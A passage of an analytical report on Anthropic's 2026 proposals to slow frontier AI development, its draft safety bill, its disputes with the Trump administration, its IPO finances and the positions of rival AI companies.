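The speed limit's effect depends on how quickly developers produce new models. If a developer trained a significantly better model every 120 days, a 60-day wait would let each model help with research for half of that cycle, and a 90-day wait for only a quarter. If AI shortened the cycle to 60 days, a 60-day wait would prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor. The rule would therefore restrict developers more as self-improvement sped up, though engineers could still continue their research with the older model.

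### How the principles differ from Anthropic's draft bill

The November principles were much stricter than the confidential draft bill Politico had obtained six weeks earlier. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the draft's conditions for blocking a model, which took their damage and casualty thresholds from California law.

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
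|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies or testers they license |
| What the government can block | A model's release or use | A release or an internal training run |
| Danger required | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Capabilities without matching safety and security, even with no imminent risk |
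| Who decides | A federal court, after the Commerce Department petitions it | An agency, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Preempted on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Free to go further in most areas |

Hashim also criticized the draft because it would have required the court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He thought its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft at the time as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

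Amodei now wrote that federal law should "primarily" be a floor for state laws, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability for harm caused by its carelessness. Anthropic had not asked for liability when it endorsed SB 53.

Several things may explain the change. Anthropic had promised to revise the draft after safety groups attacked it, and Amodei believed the technology was moving faster. Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, and their leaders wanted a bill on AI, so a stricter proposal had better prospects than it did in October. Strict rules are easier to support in an essay than in legislative text, where every definition matters, so the revised bill will be better evidence of what Anthropic would accept.

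### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic adopted a short version of the speed limit immediately. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it from the first day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer.

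The company also postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". According to Parekh's summary, Amodei said that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, a delay of that length could use up a large part of a lead over an American rival, but a much smaller part of the lead over China.

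Parekh lists three further measures. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the search.

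These steps are better evidence of sincerity than another essay would have been, because they take time and skilled labor that Anthropic could have spent on a stronger product. However, Amodei called them experiments, so the company can end them. Investors weren't alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Wedbush, an investment firm, expected little near-term effect on the company's revenue or computing needs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

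Anthropic may also have had less choice than it appeared to have. VandeHei and Allen summarize reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A company that needs those employees has a practical reason to slow down.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought 14 days was absurdly short. In September he had compared AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström raised the 50 to 85. He supposed that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits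 would total 84 days.

The legal version would slow development considerably more. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits, since the older models would continue to speed up research during each wait. Anthropic seems willing to wait 14 days on its own, and 60 to 90 days if its competitors have to wait as well. That supports Amodei's argument for a law, but it also means Anthropic hasn't yet tested the rule it wants Congress to impose.

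### Which developers and models the rules would cover

On the day of the second essay, Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that "big labs can absorb" its fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the plan wouldn't work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses were adopting. A company that adapts twenty small models to twenty tasks might have to assess and audit each one, while Anthropic would spread the same work over products used by millions.

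The objection depends on whether the rules would apply to those models. Parekh describes Amodei's framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, and a ten-person startup that adapts a model to read invoices is not one of them. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks had said that some of the ideas in Anthropic's October draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". In principle, the November framework meets that condition.

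His complaint was stronger against the October draft, which set its threshold at 10^25 computing operations. He argued that leading models use roughly 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes. The gap may be smaller, since developers seldom publish how much computing they use. Even so, a startup could reach 10^25 operations in about four months with 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the training would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

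The draft's $500 million revenue test was therefore essential for protecting startups that trained such a model. Sacks wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is more plausible as a long-term prediction, because successful startups grow and cheaper chips make a fixed threshold easier to reach.

The revenue test doesn't solve the problem of custom models. Many companies take a large model with public weights and train it a little further on their own data. A law could count only the computing power the company added, which would usually be tiny, or also count what the original developer used. Under the second rule, a bank with billions in revenue might qualify as a frontier developer by adapting a downloaded model to answer customers' questions. Congress could prevent this by counting only a company's own training, or by exempting modifications that don't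 make a model significantly more capable.

A narrower law would also miss some dangers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress excludes those models to protect small businesses, it leaves that risk to other laws, but including them makes Sacks's argument about fixed costs much stronger. Capability thresholds would partly solve this problem, because an agency could ignore a model that reads invoices and still cover a small one that could help make a biological weapon. But telling the two apart would require testing, which costs money.

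### Who would gain from a slower frontier

The speed limit would be a strange way for Anthropic to protect its lead. Delaying models that advance the frontier would mainly restrain whichever company is ahead and give its competitors time to catch up. It would also most affect developers that, like Anthropic, rely on AI for their research.

The charge of regulatory capture applies better to the power to block training. Suppose a new company has raised $1 billion, spends $50 million a month and has nothing to sell until it finishes its first frontier model. If a review delays that model by three months, the delay costs the company 15% of what it raised. An established developer could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. The newcomer would also have to find qualified evaluators and protect its weights against skilled thieves, while Anthropic has already done much of that work. This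 is the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler described, and an agency captured by the largest developers could raise it further.

Amodei could reply that few startups will try to train a frontier model, and that those that do will be handling the same dangers as Anthropic. That is a reasonable defence of the safeguards, but they would still favour companies that already have them, so the charge of regulatory capture remains more plausible here than it was against SB 53. Congress could reduce this advantage by setting deadlines for reviews and paying for smaller developers' evaluations.

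Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, distrusts Anthropic for a different reason. He agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability and doesn't accept the administration's view that companies can police themselves. But he doubts the "race to the top", Amodei's theory that a careful company at the frontier will make its rivals more careful. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in companies competing to match them while bringing superintelligence closer. He also thinks Amodei has to believe that good management can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

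### What it means that rivals ask for limits too

Anthropic's competitors published similar appeals on November 30. Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, which was a better description of conservative Washington than of the rest of the industry.

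The rivals' appeals make it harder to argue that Anthropic was inventing dangers to hurt OpenAI and Google. Those companies have their own researchers and access to unreleased models, and they would lose most from rules designed to favor Anthropic. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which is stronger evidence of concern than a public statement.

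However, the appeals weaken one of the best answers to the charge of regulatory capture. In 2025, the other large developers opposed SB 53, which suggested that the law didn't serve established companies. By late 2026, several established companies wanted limits of some kind, so that answer no longer worked. Their agreement is good evidence that the fear is widespread among people who build frontier models. But rivals can share an interest in keeping newcomers out, so their agreement does little to show that the rules would be fair to everyone else.

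The companies also wanted different things. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement, while Amodei wanted an agency that could stop a training run. Sacks's accusation of using the state against competitors therefore fits OpenAI's proposal poorly. The proposal is closer to the voluntary coordination that raises antitrust problems. Both companies' pauses support Sacks's point that a developer can slow down without permission, but neither shows that one company could do so for long while its rivals continued.

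Senate Democrats were preparing broad AI legislation for the new Congress in January 2027. Even with majorities in both houses, they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

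## What the disputes cost Anthropic and how rivals fared

Anthropic grew throughout its disputes with the administration. In November 2026, less than nine months after Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the company held the largest public share offering on record. The government had never been a big customer, so losing its contracts did little direct damage. The larger danger was that private customers and suppliers would avoid a company the government had called a national security risk, and such losses are hard to measure.

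### Revenue and valuation during the disputes

Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and November 2026. The first three valuations below come from the company's funding announcements.

| Date | Valuation | Relations with the government at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Anthropic sent its policy proposals to the White House that month |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | It endorsed SB 53 six days later |
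| February 2026 | $380 billion | It announced its first political donation the same day |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | An appeals court had upheld one designation in September |

The May round raised $65 billion and put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The November figure is the valuation at which the company went public, as reported in Combs's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

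Revenue grew even faster. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $16.2 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz puts the third quarter at $16.8 billion, 45% more than the second. These figures imply that revenue rose about 150%, from about $4.6 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, which was the first full quarter after the designation.

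Anthropic's revenue may not be directly comparable with its rivals'. According to *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings, Anthropic appears to count some sales through cloud companies in full, while its peers count only what they keep. If Amazon sold $100 of Claude and kept $20, the first method would record $100 of revenue and the second $80.

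Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from a one-off accounting charge. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue notes that were already, in effect, shares, because its share price had risen. He considers the underlying business profitable.

On November 10, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78, and it eventually sold about 980 million at $83. The share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on the first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but fell below $83 within four sessions. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blamed the drop on the company's two classes of shares, rising Treasury yields and doubts about profit, none of which involved the White House. The shares had recovered to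 $91.88 by December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

### Why growth does not show that the disputes were costless

A fast-growing company can lose a lot of business and still grow. If the disputes cost Anthropic 10% of the sales it would otherwise have made in the second quarter of 2026, for example, it would have lost about $1.3 billion, but its revenue would still have grown by 150%.

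A shortage of computing power may have hidden some of Anthropic's losses and prevented others. Particle News, a news summary site, reports that demand had strained the company's supply. A company that can't serve everyone can replace a departing customer with one who is waiting, so it loses little revenue until it has enough capacity for both.

The disputes also brought in some customers. The day after Trump's February order, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The publicity makes it even harder to estimate what Anthropic's sales would have been without the disputes.

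The cost of the June shutdown is the easiest to estimate, though only roughly. Particle News put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion around the start of that month. At that rate, the company would take in about $2.3 billion over the 18 days that the licence requirement lasted. If its two newest models would have added 10% to sales, the requirement cost it about $230 million in revenue. The 10% is a guess, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and many customers could go back to older versions of Claude.

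Growth slowed in the third quarter, just after Fable returned. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, problems with Fable's data retention, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps seasonal demand. None of those reasons is political, but some customers who tried OpenAI's models during the shutdown may have stayed with them. The revenue figures don't separate those customers from others who preferred OpenAI for other reasons.

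### Lost federal work and nervous customers

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). For 2025, that would be less than $46 million. The figure may not include Claude sold to agencies through Palantir and the cloud companies, since those companies hold the government contracts.

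The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. It also announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which suggests that the military had relied heavily on Anthropic. The company therefore lost a leading position in a market that was small but likely to grow.

Anthropic's executives described much larger losses in March, when they asked the federal court in San Francisco to block the government's actions. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, wrote that hundreds of millions of dollars in expected 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work was at risk. He thought the total could reach billions if the government frightened away other customers. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* also reported this warning.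 Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said one partner had switched to a rival's model, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. He also said two financial companies refused to sign contracts worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at any time.

Executives make these declarations under penalty of perjury, but Anthropic had to show serious harm to get an injunction, so it had a strong reason to present the worst plausible case. The estimate of billions also depended on the government continuing to press private companies to avoid Anthropic. Judge Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings on March 26, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. Rao's forecast may have been reasonable but not come true, because the court removed much of the threat.

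Customers with a right to cancel, which the financial companies demanded, may pay as much as any others, but Anthropic can't rely on that revenue when it commits to buying computing power years ahead. Nolan reports that seven months later, the company's prospectus warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra contractual protection, and that the dispute could harm the company's reputation however the lawsuits end.

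### What Anthropic told investors

In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw at the start of October, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to" Trump's February order, the supply-chain designation and the June export controls (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

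In the public version of its IPO filing, released on October 26, Anthropic warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Without naming Trump, it said officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse when awarding contracts and deciding on its employees' visas. It also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. The Commerce Department might bring back export controls, it said, and Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny.

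Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from shareholders who later claim it hid a danger, so they tend to include everything. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic doesn't say in the warnings how likely it thinks another federal action is, or how much one would cost. But few companies can cite as many recent examples of their political risks.

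According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned of a risk that tighter AI regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and expand faster. The administration has used a similar argument against Anthropic, and Vance and Sacks had opposed early regulation for much the same reason. The warning confirms that Anthropic sees this drawback as real, though the company can consistently consider regulation worthwhile despite it, especially if chip controls hold Chinese developers back.

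### How rivals fared

Anthropic's rivals agreed with the administration more often, but several of them had trouble with it too.

| Company | Federal business | Access to the White House | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lost its Pentagon work after refusing to allow all lawful uses | Officials advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump, but Amodei signed the September 2026 accord | Opposed preemption without federal safeguards and backed SB 53 |
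| OpenAI | Announced a Pentagon deal hours after Trump's order against Anthropic | Altman announced a data center project with Trump in January 2025 and signed the accord | Sought preemption and opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it |
| Google | Provides models for the Pentagon's AI platform | Signed the accord | Sought preemption with a single federal framework |
| xAI | Provides models for the Pentagon's AI platform | Musk worked for the administration until May 2025, and xAI signed the accord | Sued Colorado over its AI law |
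| Meta | Offers its open-weight models to federal agencies | Zuckerberg joined the president's science council, and Meta signed the accord | Sought preemption of conflicting state laws |
| Microsoft | Has long supplied the Pentagon with cloud computing | Nadella attended Trump's dinner for technology executives in September 2025 | Its lobbyists reportedly supported the moratorium |
| Nvidia | Sells mainly to private companies but needs federal licences for exports | Huang joined the president's science council, and Nvidia signed the accord | Huang criticized state-by-state regulation |

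OpenAI gained most directly from Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon, but its deal was unpopular. Altman conceded within days that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Federal pressure also delayed GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's good relations with the administration, although delaying a launch is less disruptive than switching off a product that customers already use.

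Nvidia had closer ties to Trump than any of the AI developers that depend on its chips, but the 2025 federal limits on H20 sales to China still led to a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued his case to Trump in person, and that access probably helped to end the restriction within three months. By comparison, one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic was still in force after eight months.

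SpaceX, which owns xAI, may have the most to lose from a dispute with Washington. When it sold shares to the public, SpaceX described strong relationships with federal agencies as critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies when the two men quarreled in June 2025. Unlike an AI company that sells to businesses, a rocket company can't easily replace the government with private customers.

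As the disputes grew, Anthropic increased its lobbying spending from $720,000 in 2024 to $3.1 million in 2025, according to its federal disclosures. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million and Meta spent $24.4 million, about eight times Anthropic's 2025 total. These figures exclude state lobbying and donations to political groups. Anthropic donated $40 million in 2026, far more than its lobbying budget.

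The quality of a company's models apparently affected its sales more than its politics did. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's while the two companies were on very different terms with the White House, and Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter mainly because customers liked OpenAI's models. Rivals' experience doesn't show that agreeing with the administration benefited them overall.

### What gave Anthropic room to resist

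Private demand mattered most. Axios credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI in June largely to its early focus on selling to businesses. Losing all its federal contracts would barely affect Anthropic's finances, so it could refuse Hegseth's terms when a company that got a third of its revenue from the Pentagon could hardly have done so.

Anthropic also had enough money to pay for years of litigation while it waited for a court ruling on the designation. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by the time it published its prospectus and still had $131 billion on hand. Investors had supplied $65 billion of that money in May, when they already knew about the conflict with the Pentagon.

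Courts and states limited what the administration could do. Lin's injunction came before most private customers had to decide whether to obey Hegseth. California, New York and Illinois passed laws Anthropic supported, so the White House couldn't block the company's policy agenda by refusing to act in Washington.

Anthropic also gained allies inside an administration that had officially rejected it, because officials at the Treasury and the National Security Agency were interested in Mythos. But a powerful model gives officials more reason to control the company that makes it, as they did in June.

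### What left it exposed

Anthropic depends on other companies for computing power. Particle News reports that it secured capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and rented a large data center connected to Musk, whose AI company competes with it. Its commitments of roughly $800 billion equal about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly, so a federal action could be serious even if it only slowed that growth. Before the prospectus was published, the private-company research firm PitchBook (2026) said in a note that the shares would carry a higher risk premium unless Anthropic showed a credible plan for using several vendors after 2029.

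Anthropic's largest suppliers, including Amazon and Google, also sell to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic would have made them choose between the company and the Pentagon. This was probably the most dangerous measure in any of the disputes, because Anthropic could have survived without government customers but not without cloud computing. MLex's *Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation felt across broader AI industry* describes how close business ties among AI companies spread the risk from one to another.

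These partners have strong reasons to want Anthropic to succeed. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But in the same quarter, Amazon warned the Treasury about Fable just before the export controls. An investor with its own government business and security concerns won't always protect the company it has invested in.

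The June controls also showed that Anthropic needs federal permission to serve foreigners, wherever they live. As Zhou notes, the prospectus warns of further limits on customers with links to China. Those would cost the company little, because it had already stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, but another licence requirement covering every foreign user would be far worse.

The stock market listing exposes Anthropic to new risks from political disputes. At a value of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price erases $15 billion, 75 times the full value of the Pentagon agreement. Founders who control 50.1% of the vote don't have to give in to unhappy shareholders. But shareholders can sue if they think the company misled them about its political risks, and employees who own shares will see how a public quarrel with the president affects their savings.

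### Whether Anthropic softened its positions

Anthropic told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios' conclusion that Anthropic had no plans to change its behavior. Anthropic's actions on the disputed issues mostly support that conclusion. The company kept its two limits on military use after losing its contracts, continued to oppose chip sales to China, and asked for stricter federal rules in November 2026 than it had in 2025.

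Anthropic did change its tone. On March 5, two days after the designation, Amodei apologized for how he had written about the administration and OpenAI in the leaked memo to employees.

Anthropic made a more important change on February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. It published a new version of its responsible scaling policy, dropping its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to make such promises while its competitors pressed ahead. The Pentagon hadn't asked for this change, and a new policy takes longer to write than the final round of contract talks lasted. The administration may still have contributed indirectly, because Anthropic also cited the lack of progress on federal safety rules.

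Anthropic made concessions in June, accepting stricter filters and closer federal testing to get its models back on the market. But it had called for government testing since March 2025, so officials were partly forcing it to do what it had recommended.

The October draft bill is harder to interpret. It offered to give up state laws, as the White House wanted, but Anthropic had always preferred a national standard. If federal pressure influenced the draft's limits on the Commerce Department, it made Anthropic warier of the government rather than more willing to agree with it. Criticism from safety groups then pushed the company towards stricter proposals, so these allies may have changed its position more than its opponents did.

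Mowshowitz saw a different kind of softening in the prospectus, which he thought played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would invite outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, the company announced that it had postponed training its next model, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.
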